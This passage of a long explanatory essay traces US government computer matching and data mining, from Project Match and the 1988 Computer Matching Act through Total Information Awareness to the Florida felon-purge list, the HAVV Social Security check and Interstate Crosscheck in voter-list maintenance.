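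The government's legal arguments were hard to reconcile. The Justice Department said agencies did not have to notify employees because Project Match was a law enforcement program. Opponents replied that a criminal investigation was hardly a routine use of payroll records. OMB, which oversees the Privacy Act, told a member of Congress that compatibility "is ultimately largely a matter of judgment". In practice, the routine use exception barely limited Project Match.

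### Kusserow and Shattuck

By the early 1980s, the best-known advocate of matching was Richard Kusserow, inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, HEW's successor. John Shattuck of the American Civil Liberties Union was a leading critic. In 1984, the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* published their arguments side by side as *Computer matching: should it be banned?*

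Kusserow argued mainly that matching saves public money. One of his projects compared Social Security payments with Medicare's records of deaths. By 1983 it had recovered about $7.5 million, and he expected it to save $25.2 million in all. The potential savings from matching were much larger. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had estimated that five welfare programs misspent about $867 million in fiscal 1978–79 because recipients had not properly reported their income and assets. In 1982 testimony, GAO endorsed matching as a relatively cheap way to reduce such errors, provided that agencies respected privacy law and due process.

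Kusserow also argued that matching protects honest claimants, because a program with a fixed budget has less for people who qualify if it pays people who do not, and because cheating erodes public support for everyone on the rolls. In a 1979 poll, 87% of Americans said that agencies were justified in checking welfare rolls against employment records.

Shattuck objected that a match searches everyone on a list, although the government has no reason to suspect any of them. The police need evidence against a particular person before a judge will let them search a house, whereas a matching program searches millions of records to find someone to suspect. Shattuck added that matching reverses the presumption of innocence, because anyone the computer flags must then prove that nothing is wrong.

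In 1982 Massachusetts compared its welfare rolls with bank records and identified about 600 recipients whose accounts exceeded the legal limit. It sent termination notices to about 160 of them, but more than 110 of those notices were based on wrong information. Some involved an incorrect Social Security number, and others involved accounts that held money in trust for a burial. To settle a lawsuit, officials later agreed to check a second identifier and investigate more thoroughly.

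The case counts against Kusserow's proposal that, in large matches, officials could verify a sample of the results and then take corrective measures, proceeding cautiously where they had doubts about an individual. Officials can learn from a sample that a program is unreliable, but they still won't know which of the remaining recipients has a burial account. Project Match had avoided this problem by sending each case to a state for review.

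Careful review resolves the complaint about the burden of proof, but not the complaint about searching people without suspicion, which would hold even if every match were correct. The courts gave the second complaint little support. In 1975 a federal court rejected the privacy claim of a veteran whose disability benefits were reduced after a match revealed his Social Security income. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in records that belong to the bank, and the same reasoning may apply to government files.

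In practice, agencies most often searched welfare recipients and federal employees, a narrower group than Shattuck's "everyone." A presidential commission on waste had recommended using matching to check large contractors' bills too, but agencies seldom did so.

### The evidence in 1986

The Office of Technology Assessment surveyed federal agencies and found that the number of matches had nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. The agencies reported 110 matching programs. They could supply record counts for only a fifth of the matches, but those alone drew on more than 2 billion separate records. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which was supposed to monitor matching, had received only 56 reports of matching programs in six years. Many matches fell outside OMB's definition of a matching program, and agencies classified others under routine uses they had already published.

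OMB's first guidelines, from 1979, allowed a match only if its financial benefit significantly outweighed its cost and the potential harm to individuals. Agencies made quick estimates to satisfy the rule, and OMB never disapproved a match. In 1982 it dropped the requirements for a cost-benefit analysis and advance notice to Congress. Of the 37 agency offices that reported in the survey that they took part in matching, three had analyzed costs and benefits beforehand and four had done so afterward.

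The share of matches that agencies confirmed as accurate ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The Commerce Department compared 22,000 records in a search for employees collecting unemployment benefits and found 98 matches, of which it confirmed about 10. The Education Department said it had confirmed all 46,860 matches in a search for federal employees who were behind on their student loans. An unpaid loan is a definite fact in the lender's own file, whereas eligibility for a benefit may depend on dates, hours and family circumstances.

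The best evidence for savings came from the researchers David Greenberg and Douglas Wolf, who studied four local programs that compared welfare rolls with wage records. Benefits were 1.19 to 2.67 times costs, not counting any deterrence of cheating, which the researchers could not measure. But they had chosen programs that worked well, with good wage data and enough staff to follow up, so the results do not show that an average match paid for itself.

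Matching also addressed only part of HEW's losses. The department's inspector general had estimated these at $5.5 billion to $6.5 billion a year, and fraud by clients accounted for about 3% of that. The rest came from poor management and misuse of programs.

The assessment found no firm evidence on whether matching was cost-effective, and concluded that electronic exchanges were creating a "de facto national database". In its June 1987 testimony to Congress, *Computer Matching*, GAO said that no established method existed for weighing the costs and benefits. Agencies generally decided informally which matches to run.

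### What the 1988 Act requires

Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act. It lets agencies search records without suspicion but regulates how they conduct the searches and what they may do with the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, the law covers computerized comparisons that are used to administer federal benefit programs or that draw on federal personnel or payroll records. The comparison may be between two federal agencies or between a federal agency and a state or local one. Project Match would have met both criteria.

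An agency that wants to run such a program must follow these steps:

1. It signs a written agreement with the agency supplying the records. The agreement states the purpose, legal authority, expected savings, plan for verifying results and date for destroying the data.
2. It estimates the costs and benefits, although its review board can waive this.
3. It obtains approval from the data integrity board of each federal agency involved. The boards consist of senior officials of the agency, and a refusal can be appealed to OMB.
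4. It sends the agreement to Congress, publishes a notice in the *Federal Register* and waits 30 days.
5. It tells people when they apply for a benefit, and periodically afterward, that it may match their information.
6. Before it cuts or denies anyone's benefits, it independently verifies the result, tells the person what it found and allows time to contest it, normally 30 days unless the program sets another period.

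The final step addresses what went wrong in Massachusetts. When a match turns up an asset, the agency must confirm the amount and check whether the person has access to it. These checks should reveal a burial trust. Congress had already imposed a similar rule on several state-run benefit programs in 1984. A board can waive verification if the match shows only who received a federal benefit and how much, and the board is highly confident that the data are accurate.

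An agreement lasts up to 18 months, and the boards can extend it for one more year. The following matches need no agreement at all:

- **Statistics and research.** The results must contain no personal identifiers, or the agency must be unable to use them in decisions about particular people.
- **Criminal investigations.** The exclusion applies only to agencies whose main function is criminal law enforcement, and only after they have opened an investigation of a named person.
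- **Taxes.** Matches for tax administration are exempt, as are some programs that seize refunds to pay debts.
- **Internal and personnel matches.** An agency may compare its own systems, or run routine administrative matches on federal personnel, if it does not aim to take adverse action against federal personnel.
- **Security.** Counterintelligence and background checks for security clearances are exempt.

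The exclusion for internal matches lets offices that count as one agency under the Privacy Act compare their files on the public without an agreement. The definition of a matching program leaves a larger gap, because it covers only comparisons that involve benefits or federal payrolls. If an agency compared its tax or travel records with a list of protesters to investigate them, the comparison would ordinarily fall outside the definition and need no board's approval. The rest of the Privacy Act would still apply, including its restriction on records of political activity.

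### Boards that refused nothing

GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) examined how the 1988 law worked in its first years. It found that agencies were not giving proposed matches a full and earnest review. The new process had not led the data integrity boards to cancel an existing program or refuse a new one, and GAO saw no evidence that the boards considered privacy when deciding. Agencies also calculated costs and benefits in very different ways, since OMB had given them no specific guidance. The boards barely examined the matches they approved, so it is hard to attribute the lack of refusals to agencies dropping weak proposals early.

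The boards had little reason to be strict. Their members worked for the agencies that wanted the matches, and those agencies would get credit for the savings. The Australian researcher Roger Clarke studied cost-benefit analysis as a control on matching in two countries and judged it ineffective without outside controls.

Agencies complained that the process was too slow, even though it blocked little. Officials at six agencies told GAO for a 2014 report that reviews took too much time and staff and that agreements expired too soon. Staff of four inspectors general said the need for board approval discouraged them from matching data. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, sided with the inspectors general in *Data Matching Barriers Prevent Inspectors General from Reaching Full Potential*. An inspector general investigating an agency had to ask boards of agency officials for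 permission to match data, which created a conflict of interest if those officials had something to hide.

Congress accepted the argument and exempted fraud matches by the Department of Health and Human Services in 2010. In 2016 it exempted matches by all federal inspectors general in their audits and investigations. These exemptions allowed the office that ran Project Match to repeat it without a matching agreement.

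## Total Information Awareness and the search for suspicious patterns

Project Match compared two lists to find people whose records conflicted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department began work on a broader system that would search travel, financial, medical and government records together for combinations of activity that might precede a terrorist attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops experimental technology for the military, ran the project, called Total Information Awareness (TIA). Congress cut off its funding in September 2003, but some of the research continued in classified programs.

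### What DARPA set out to build

DARPA put John Poindexter in charge. He was a retired admiral and a former national security adviser to President Ronald Reagan. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, though an appeals court overturned the verdict.

In *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, Poindexter (2002) compared finding terrorists to finding submarines "in an ocean of noise". Terrorists have to travel, communicate and buy things, and these transactions leave records. His office planned software that would treat databases around the world as one. The records of interest included phone calls, payments, border crossings, and education, housing, medical and veterinary files, according to Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025). Private companies held much of this data.

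DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) explains how a search would work. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine an attack and work out which transactions it would require, such as a scouting trip, specialized training or the purchase of bomb materials. Other analysts would search the databases they could lawfully use for people whose records fit that pattern. They would then look for links between those people and others, debate competing explanations, and give officials options for stopping the attack.

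DARPA would not run the finished system. Poindexter's deputy, Robert Popp, said that other agencies would decide how to use it and that Congress would have to address the privacy laws, according to Government Executive's *Total information unawareness* (2002). DARPA requested $53.8 million over three years to integrate the tools, and separate budgets paid for most of the tools themselves. One goal was a set of patterns covering at least 90% of known foreign terrorist attacks.

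By May 2003, nine military and intelligence organizations, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), had agreed to join the test network. Their analysts used the software on problems such as finding relationships in data from detainees captured in Afghanistan. DARPA said all its tests used either lawfully obtained intelligence or artificial data. To make the artificial data, it planned to simulate billions of ordinary transactions and have a red team hide a fictional plot among them. DARPA had only begun to test whether the software could find such plots without too many false alarms, and had no results to report.

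### Starting from a suspect or from a pattern

A subject-based search starts with a known person or thing and follows its links to others. For example, the FBI might look up everyone who shares an address with a suspected bomber. A pattern-based search starts with a description of suspicious behavior and looks for anyone who fits it. TIA included tools for both, but the pattern-based search caused most of the controversy because it would examine people nobody suspected.

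The government justified TIA by pointing to its own failure to connect information it already had before September 11. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer who specialized in linking records, and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute argue that this failure supports only the subject-based search.

Their main example is Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the hijackers. In January 2000 both attended a terrorist meeting in Malaysia that was under surveillance. The CIA learned in March that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but did not tell the FBI. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in late August 2001, it gave the job to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Al-Hazmi's name and address had appeared in the San Diego phone book. Investigators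 who found the pair could have followed shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards to several of the other hijackers.

Jonas and Harper admit that this is "Monday morning quarterbacking", but the case supports their view that the FBI and CIA needed focus and cooperation more than new algorithms. It also supports some consolidation, because investigators can follow a suspect's links faster when they can search different agencies' records together. Jonas and Harper themselves wanted investigators to be able to gather information on specific suspects more efficiently.

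A subject-based search, which starts from a named person, protects the public only if the agency needs a good reason to choose that person. The IRS's Special Service Staff, for example, started with names it took from FBI lists of activists.

### Privacy objections and DARPA's replies

The American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by Brookings, said that Total Information Awareness was the closest thing to "Big Brother" the government had ever seriously considered. Critics feared that an agency would use the system to compile files on Americans, as the Army had done in the 1960s. In May 2003 DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, saying that the old name had given some people the impression that it was for compiling dossiers on citizens.

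DARPA also replied that its targets were foreign terrorists, that its tools would search only data an agency could legally see, and that it was paying for research on privacy. The last point had some substance, since DARPA budgeted $13.8 million over three years for privacy technology, about a quarter of what it planned to spend on integrating TIA.

The central idea was "selective revelation". An independently controlled device, which researchers called a privacy appliance, would stand between the analyst and the data. An analyst might ask how many people had bought a certain chemical and then flown to a certain city. The appliance would search the identifiable records but return only a general answer, such as a number. The analyst would need further permission to see names. The appliance would also keep a log that nobody could alter, so auditors could trace misuse to a particular user.

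This design would have made casual snooping harder, but the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) shows its limits. Data that seem safe when released separately from each database can identify people once an analyst combines them. The design also did nothing to limit the harm when an authorized user obtained fully linked, named records. And because no profile of a terrorist is close to perfect, some of the people an analyst unmasked would be innocent. The council therefore called the privacy-preserving examination of identifiable records "fundamentally a contradiction in terms", though it thought good design and strict auditing could still provide substantial protection.

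There was also reason to doubt that TIA would stay focused on foreigners. The ACLU told a Pentagon advisory committee that program officials had acknowledged wanting Congress to lift a restriction on using TIA against Americans. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) noted that senior Pentagon officials had described how law enforcement as well as intelligence agencies might use TIA. DARPA insisted it was not building a system for domestic policing.

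The inspector general's audit criticized DARPA for treating privacy once the system was in use as someone else's responsibility, and for skipping a privacy impact assessment, which explains how a new system will protect personal information. The audit did not conclude that TIA had violated anyone's privacy. DARPA replied that no law required an assessment for this research. The inspector general agreed but thought one would have been prudent, since the Pentagon might otherwise pay for a system it could not lawfully deploy.

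### The 2003 funding cut and what survived

Congress first acted in February 2003, when it passed a measure by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that barred the use of TIA against Americans without congressional approval. The measure also required the research to stop unless DARPA reported within 90 days on the program's likely effectiveness, its effects on civil liberties and the laws that applied to it. DARPA delivered the report on May 20.

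That summer, senators publicized another of Poindexter's projects, a market in which traders could have bet on events such as terrorist attacks. The Pentagon canceled the market, and Poindexter resigned. Despite the report, a defense spending law cut off money for TIA and any successor on September 30, and Congress directed DARPA to close Poindexter's office.

The same law exempted foreign intelligence "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" that a classified annex described. Agencies could deploy these tools only for military operations abroad, or for intelligence activities conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, Congress let four research projects continue, three of which had been part of TIA.

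In February 2006, the journalist Shane Harris reported in the *National Journal* on what had happened to the research, drawing on documents and intelligence sources. According to the National Research Council's summary of his findings, much of it had moved to a group that built technology mainly for the NSA. Officials had renamed key projects, apparently to hide their origins, but kept their funding, often under the same contracts.

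The law and Harris's reporting are good evidence that the research continued. They do not show that anyone used the tools to search Americans' medical or credit card records for suspicious patterns. The work was now secret, so the public also lost a way to find out. Work on the privacy appliance, however, ended with TIA. The legal scholar K.A. Taipale had warned that the cut would be a "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties, because Congress had given up a public program it could have supervised.

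Other agencies were also searching for patterns. In 2004, government auditors counted 14 current or planned data-mining programs for analyzing intelligence or finding terrorists. Ten of them used personal information.

### Would the search have worked?

Jonas and Harper cite a calculation that a program that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people would produce about 3 million false suspects in a search of nearly 300 million Americans. Even if the program also flagged all 19 September 11 hijackers, only about one flag in 158,000 would be correct. The FBI could not investigate 3 million people, and trying would take agents away from real leads.

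The calculation shows that a 1% error rate would make the search unworkable, but the 1% was an assumption, and nobody had measured the real rate. A real search could also work in stages. If a second test wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent people flagged by the first, about 30,000 would remain. The second test would probably flag more than that, because the same innocent fact, such as a job that involves explosives, could trigger both tests.

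In another of their examples, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched its records soon after the attacks for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including their ethnicity and religion. His final list was much smaller, with 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. More than 99% of the names were wrong, but the FBI could have checked them all. A random list of that length would almost certainly have contained no hijackers.

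Jonas and Harper reply that Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated. This is a strong objection, because a program designed after an attack can select for features its designer has just read about. Asher's list also missed 14 of the 19 hijackers and singled out Muslims. The list shows that a search can avoid producing millions of false suspects, but it does not show that anyone could have produced the same list in August 2001.

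The more serious problem is the shortage of examples. A bank can train software to detect credit card fraud because it gets thousands of confirmed cases a year and soon learns which alarms were false. Baggage scanners can be trained in a similar way, since inspectors can open a suspicious bag and check. The National Research Council knew of no data set that covered a varied group of people and correctly labeled the terrorists among them. Without one, a program has little to learn from. Its designers can estimate its false alarms by investigating a sample of the people it flags, but they cannot easily tell how many terrorists it misses.

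One way around the shortage is to look for anything unusual. This fails because ordinary people often do unusual things, and the more habits a program examines, the more people stand out. Suppose it tracks 20 unrelated habits and flags the most extreme 5% of people on each one. About 64% of the population would be flagged at least once. The program could be set to flag only people with several unusual habits, but there would still be no evidence that those habits had anything to do with terrorism.

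The National Research Council concluded that automated terrorist identification was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It was referring mainly to searches for unexplained anomalies. It thought that analysts might usefully search for patterns from past attacks, or for steps that a particular kind of attack would require, as long as nobody was arrested or denied a right solely because of a match. Such searches could at least force terrorists to abandon methods that had worked.

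That exception covers much of what DARPA proposed. The agency told Congress that it would look for patterns that experts had linked to terrorism, rather than for unusual behavior in general. But it was also funding software to learn patterns automatically, and the shortage of examples applies fully to that work. The Council's findings do not prove that every part of TIA would have failed, but they leave little support for automatic pattern learning, its most ambitious part.

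### Which limits remain

Some of the obstacles came from the limits of the technology at the time. Much of the information on terrorists was in foreign-language text, audio and video, which software handled poorly. Linking records was error-prone, and a human analyst had to read the file behind each flag. Language models can now translate and summarize such material cheaply, so a long list of flags is much less expensive to review. Joining more databases could also help distinguish a farmer buying fertilizer from a bomber buying it.

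More computing power does not give software more terrorist attacks to learn from. Even the 19 September 11 hijackers are closer to one example than to 19, because they all followed the same plan. Designers can invent plots for training, but the software then learns what the designers expect, and real plotters can change their behavior once they know what it looks for. A language model can review files faster and at lower cost than a human analyst, but neither can identify a guilty person from a file that contains nothing to distinguish them from an innocent one.

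This scarcity of known examples does not protect political groups, because an agency looking for supporters of a party or protest movement could learn from thousands of them. The National Research Council was especially wary of programs that infer people's intentions from their contacts, memberships and reading. It considered suspecting people on such grounds a step toward guilt by association and "thought crime".

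### Later safeguards

In 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld appointed a Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee to propose safeguards that would keep the Pentagon's data mining within US privacy law, according to KDnuggets (2004). The committee heard more than 60 witnesses and reported in March 2004. It called data mining "a vital tool in the fight against terrorism" but found that DARPA had "stumbled badly", according to ASIS's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004). It recommended that agency heads authorize such searches in writing and that analysts use anonymized data where possible. To search identifiable records, analysts would need approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that meets in secret, CBS News reported.

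Congress did not adopt the court requirement. Five years later a bipartisan committee of the Constitution Project (2009), a legal policy group, wrote that government data mining had "substantially avoided direct regulation".

Harper (2007) told the Senate that secrecy made it difficult to determine which programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked. Later that year, Congress passed the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act, which requires agencies to report annually on their pattern-based searches for terrorists or criminals. They must describe the data and methods, assess how well each program works, and explain its effects on privacy. Agencies can put sensitive details in a nonpublic annex.

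The Act does not forbid any search, and its definition of data mining is narrow. It excludes searches that start from a particular person or group, so an agency that traced everyone connected to a protest organizer would not have to report it. It also excludes searches whose only purpose is to detect fraud, waste or abuse in government programs, and officials now give that purpose as their main reason for consolidating data.

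In March 2012 the Obama administration relaxed the rules for the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence on terrorism from across the government. The center could already obtain other agencies' records about ordinary people, but guidelines from 2008 generally required it to delete information about Americans if it found no link to terrorism within 180 days. The new guidelines let it keep such information for up to five years. They also let it copy entire databases and run pattern-based searches on the copies, subject to the 2007 reporting law.

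Officials argued that a record's importance may become clear only when new intelligence arrives. They cited the attempted bombing of an airliner on December 25, 2009, when different agencies had each held separate pieces of information about the attacker beforehand. The argument has some force, since an analyst cannot check a new name against deleted records. But it would justify keeping almost any record, because nobody can predict whose name will come up next. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2012 that Mary Ellen Callahan, the chief privacy officer at Homeland Security, had objected internally that the change would alter the government's relationship with the public.

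The center had to train its analysts, audit their searches and agree on terms with each agency that supplied data. It could search the copied records by name without a court's permission, although Rumsfeld's committee had recommended requiring such permission eight years earlier.

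## Matching voter lists before 2025

State election officials match records because voters move and die, and few people tell the election office. Huber, Meredith and colleagues report in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (2021) that about 10% of Americans change address each year and that as many as one registration in eight may be out of date. Federal law requires states to make a reasonable effort to remove outdated registrations, a job officials call list maintenance.

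Some of the problems that matching is meant to catch are real. After Miami's 1997 mayoral election, investigators found that someone had cast ballots in the names of dead people, and the courts removed the winner. Duplicate registrations are also common. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated that about 1.6 million people who voted in 2012 had a second registration in another state. Nearly all of them had moved, but a leftover registration gives its owner, or someone else, a chance to cast an extra vote. The Heritage Foundation's *The Double Voting Problem* cites this risk in arguing for more matching. It reports that some large states shared no data with others, and that some that did share data ignored the reports they got back.

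The other risk is removing someone who can still vote. *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025) describes how advocates on one side call removals "purging" and those on the other call the lists "dirty". The number of eligible voters a program removes depends largely on its matching rule and on what officials do with a match.

### Florida's felon list

Florida's legislature responded to the Miami election by requiring the state to hire a private company to find ineligible voters. The company, DBT Online, compared the state's voter file with records of deaths, felony convictions and grants of clemency. At the time, Florida barred people with felony convictions from voting unless the governor and cabinet restored their rights.

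The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election* describes the rule for matching voters to felons. Birth dates had to match, but last names needed only a 90% match. Nicknames counted as matches, and first and middle names could be in either order, so Deborah Ann matched Ann Deborah. County election supervisors had asked for exact matches, and DBT told the state that looser matching would produce many false positives. A lawyer for the state elections division replied that the division wanted "more names that possibly aren't matches", and that the supervisors could make the final decision.

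In May 2000, DBT delivered a corrected list with 57,746 possible felons. An earlier version had included about 8,000 people whose Texas convictions were for misdemeanors. The state's elections director believed nobody had lost their registration because of the error, but two legislators said many of those people found out on Election Day that they were off the rolls.

DBT's statistician had found five errors in 6,760 records and put the accuracy of its process at 99.9%. But according to the commission, that test looked for ineligible voters whom the method had failed to identify. It therefore provided little information about eligible voters on the list. Appeals to the state police were better evidence: of about 5,000 people who appealed, about half turned out to have no Florida felony conviction. This overstates the error rate for the whole list, since people with no conviction had more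 reason to appeal, and some whose appeals succeeded may have had convictions elsewhere.

The plan relied on the counties to catch mistakes, and they did so unevenly. Broward and Palm Beach counties refused to use the list. Leon County's supervisor wrote to voters that he did not know whether the list was accurate. He could confirm only 34 of nearly 700 names. Miami-Dade told people that they had a felony conviction and would lose their registration in 30 days unless they showed otherwise. Its supervisor admitted this was "kind of a reverse process". Willie D. Whiting, a clergyman in Tallahassee, learned at his polling place that he was off the rolls because a Willie J. Whiting, born two days later, had a felony record. Poll workers let him vote after he threatened to call a lawyer.

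DBT could have matched some people correctly and still listed them wrongly. Florida told people whose home states had already restored their rights to apply for clemency again, although two state appeals courts had ruled that people who arrived in Florida with their civil rights did not need to.

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Nobody knows how many eligible people the list kept from voting, partly because counties did not have to report whom they removed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Florida Net Too Wide in Purge of Voter Rolls*, the state let DBT's contract expire, and the legislature repealed the law behind the contract and funded a statewide voter database instead.

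Florida tried again in 2004 with a new list, but scrapped it that July after reporters found that it missed most felons who identified as Hispanic (Sun Journal, 2004). The new matching rule also compared race, which reduced false matches. But voters could register as Hispanic, and the crime database had no such category, so Hispanic voters' records in the two databases did not match.

### The Social Security check on new voters

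After the 2000 election, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002. It required every state to keep one computerized voter list and to check the details of new registrants. States first compare an applicant's driver's license number with motor vehicle records. If the applicant has no license, the state sends the Social Security Administration the applicant's name, birth date and last four digits of their Social Security number.

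Unlike Florida's rule, this one missed true matches. The Social Security Administration Office of the Inspector General's *Quick Response Evaluation* (2009) explains that the software required first and last names to match exactly. "Mary Smth" did not match Mary Smith, and Greg did not match Gregory. In the year to September 2008, states sent about 7.7 million requests, and 31% came back as "no match". In three other programs, which used the whole nine-digit Social Security number and allowed small errors, the no-match rate was between 6% and 15%.

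The 31% no-match rate is a poor estimate of how many voters the system wrongly failed to match. Nevada produced 716,252 of the no-matches, from 744,913 requests, and without it the national rate would have been about 24%. The inspector general attributed about 83,000 no-matches to errors in first or last names and 65,000 to compound names such as Jones-Smith. Together, these problems explain at most about 6% of all no-matches. The Social Security Administration Office of the Inspector General's *Monitoring Controls for the Help America Vote Verification Program* (2010) reports that states' repeat submissions of the same voters made up about 32% of that year's requests. Some applicants presumably also gave the wrong digits.

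Nobody knew how many no-matches were mistakes, because the agency had never tested the system's accuracy and had no way to run sample data through it. One flaw the agency did know about was that the software had been designed to return "no match" for about 4 million records that carried a mark left over from a 1972 conversion from computer cards to tape.

The check is still in use, and its failure rate is now lower. The Social Security Administration's *Weekly Data for Help America Vote Verification (HAVV) Transactions by State* shows 856,880 no-matches in about 6 million requests in 2025, or 14%. The rate was 2.5% in Missouri, 92% in Nevada and 97% in Maryland. Most of the difference probably comes from which records states send and how they prepare them, since voters' own mistakes are unlikely to vary that much between states.

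The consequences of a failed match also vary by state because the 2002 law does not define "match" or "verify", as Project Vote's *No Match, No Vote* (2010) points out. Many states let people who fail the check register and show identification later, but a few refused to register them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted three such states before the 2008 election and joined a lawsuit against one of them, Florida. Georgia put registrations on hold over differences as small as a typing error until it eased its "exact match" law in 2019. Research cited in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* indicates that the law could mainly affect non-white voters.

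Officials also disagreed about when to run the check. In October 2008 the Social Security Administration asked six states to review their procedures, because the states were sending so many requests that they might be checking people who had licenses. The National Association of Secretaries of State replied that the law required the checks, according to Facing South's *Voting Rights Watch* (2008), and state officials pointed to a surge in new registrations.

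### Why so many voters share a name and birth date

The Social Security check compares an applicant with one record that should exist. Searching for people who are registered twice is harder because the official does not know whether a second record exists, and two people with the same name and birth date look the same as one person registered twice.

Such coincidences are more common than most people expect. According to the Brennan Center, 417 people named Robert Smith voted in New Jersey in 2004. They form 417 × 416 ÷ 2 = 86,736 different pairs. If two unrelated voters have a 1 in 25,000 chance of sharing a full birth date, the expected number of pairs who share one is

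86,736 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 3.5

The chance of finding at least one such pair is about 97%. But any particular Robert Smith has less than a 2% chance of sharing his birth date with another, so an official looking at a single pair finds coincidence hard to believe.

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of people, so a list with ten times as many Robert Smiths would have about 100 times as many coincidental matches. When state voter files are combined, the number of false matches therefore grows faster than the number of voters.

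Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt applied this reasoning to a whole state in *Seeing Double Voting* (2008). They found 884 pairs of New Jersey vote records from 2004 with the same first name, last name and birth date. To see how many would arise by chance, they ran simulations that gave each voter a random birthday and a birth year drawn at random from the ages of actual voters. They concluded that between 300 and 500 people had voted twice, so roughly half of the pairs were coincidences.

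Even that was probably too high, because people who share a first name tend to be close in age. If all 417 Robert Smiths had been born within the same 30 years, the expected number of coincidences would rise from 3.5 to about 8. Goel and colleagues applied McDonald and Levitt's method to a national voter file and estimated about 200,000 double votes. Their own method, which allowed for changes in the popularity of names, gave about 22,000.

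### Counting double votes without naming the voters

Goel and colleagues began with a commercial file of 126 million votes cast in 2012. They set aside records with suspicious birth dates, such as the first of the month, which clerks sometimes enter when they don't know the real date. They then grouped voters by first name, last name and birth year. For each group, they estimated the number of people who voted twice as

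*k* = (*m* − *cs*) / (1 − *s*)

Here *m* is the number of pairs in the group who share a birthday, *c* is the number of all possible pairs, and *s* is the chance that two different people in the group share a birthday. The estimate of *s* takes into account, for example, that more babies are born on weekdays and that women named June are often born in June.

Fifty voters who share a name and a birth year form 1,225 pairs, and about 3.4 of these should share a birthday by chance. If the file contains four such pairs, the estimate is 0.6 of a double voter. A fraction of a voter makes no sense for one name, but the errors tend to cancel out when the researchers add up millions of groups. The method can therefore estimate the amount of double voting without identifying the double voters.

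The national estimate was about 33,000 double votes, or one for every 4,000 voters. But clerks sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the poll book next to his old registration in South Carolina. When the researchers compared Philadelphia's paper poll books from 2010 with its electronic records, they found that 1% of the registrations with no vote in the poll book had one in the electronic file. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about one in 13,000, and a rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. Philadelphia's error rate may not match the national rate, so one in 4,000 is best read as an upper limit, though it leaves out anyone who deliberately registered under different details.

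### Interstate Crosscheck

Starting in 2005, Kansas ran the Interstate Crosscheck program, the best-known search for double registrations. Participating states sent in their voter files, and Kansas returned a list of registrations that matched one in another state on first name, last name and birth date. Kris Kobach, then Kansas's secretary of state, promoted it as a way to find people who voted twice. In 2012 the program compared more than 45 million records and flagged over a million.

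Goel and colleagues obtained the list that Iowa received before the 2012 election. It showed whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers agreed. When both states had those digits, the researchers could separate most real duplicates from coincidences.

| Pairs of registrations sent to Iowa, 2012 | Number |
|---|---|
| Same first name, last name and birth date | 100,140 |
| Digits missing from at least one record | 65,240 |
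| Digits known and different | 8,913 |
| Digits known and the same | 25,987 |
| Same digits, and both registrations used to vote | 7 |
| Same digits, and only the earlier registration used to vote | 2,542 |

Where the digits were known, about three-quarters of the pairs were the same person registered twice. Crosscheck was therefore fairly good at finding duplicate registrations, but very bad at identifying fraud. Both registrations had been used to vote in 1,483 of the pairs with known digits, and the digits matched in only seven of these. Anyone who treated the 1,483 pairs as double voters would have been wrong more than 99% of the time.

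Crosscheck advised states to cancel the registration with the earlier date if the digits agreed and the middle names were consistent. Indiana wrote a similar rule into law. But the earlier registration is sometimes the one in use. A voter might register in Iowa, move to Kansas, and later return to Iowa, where the county reactivates the old entry without changing its date. States also differ in which date they record, with some using the voter's first registration and others the latest update.

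In the Iowa data, canceling the earlier registration would have stopped seven double votes but removed 2,542 registrations that people had used to cast their only vote. This would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented, though some of those voters could have registered again in time. About nine in ten cancellations would have affected registrations that were unused or belonged to a double voter. The ratio comes from one state's matches, but it would still be about 36 to 1 if double voting were ten times as common.

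Security and legal problems stopped Crosscheck. A Homeland Security audit found vulnerabilities in 2017, and states did not use the program again. Associated Press reporter Roxana Hegeman wrote that Florida officials had also released the partial Social Security numbers of 945 Kansas voters in response to a public records request. The American Civil Liberties Union of Kansas sued, and in a December 2019 settlement Kansas suspended the program until it installed a list of safeguards. Earlier that year, a federal appeals court had blocked Indiana from using Crosscheck matches to cancel registrations immediately. Critics also called the program an attempt to suppress the votes of people of color, according to ProPublica's *Kansas Abandons Technology Trumpeted by Kris Kobach, Trump's Onetime Voter Fraud Czar*, but Goel and colleagues did not test that charge.

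### ERIC and the voters who had not moved

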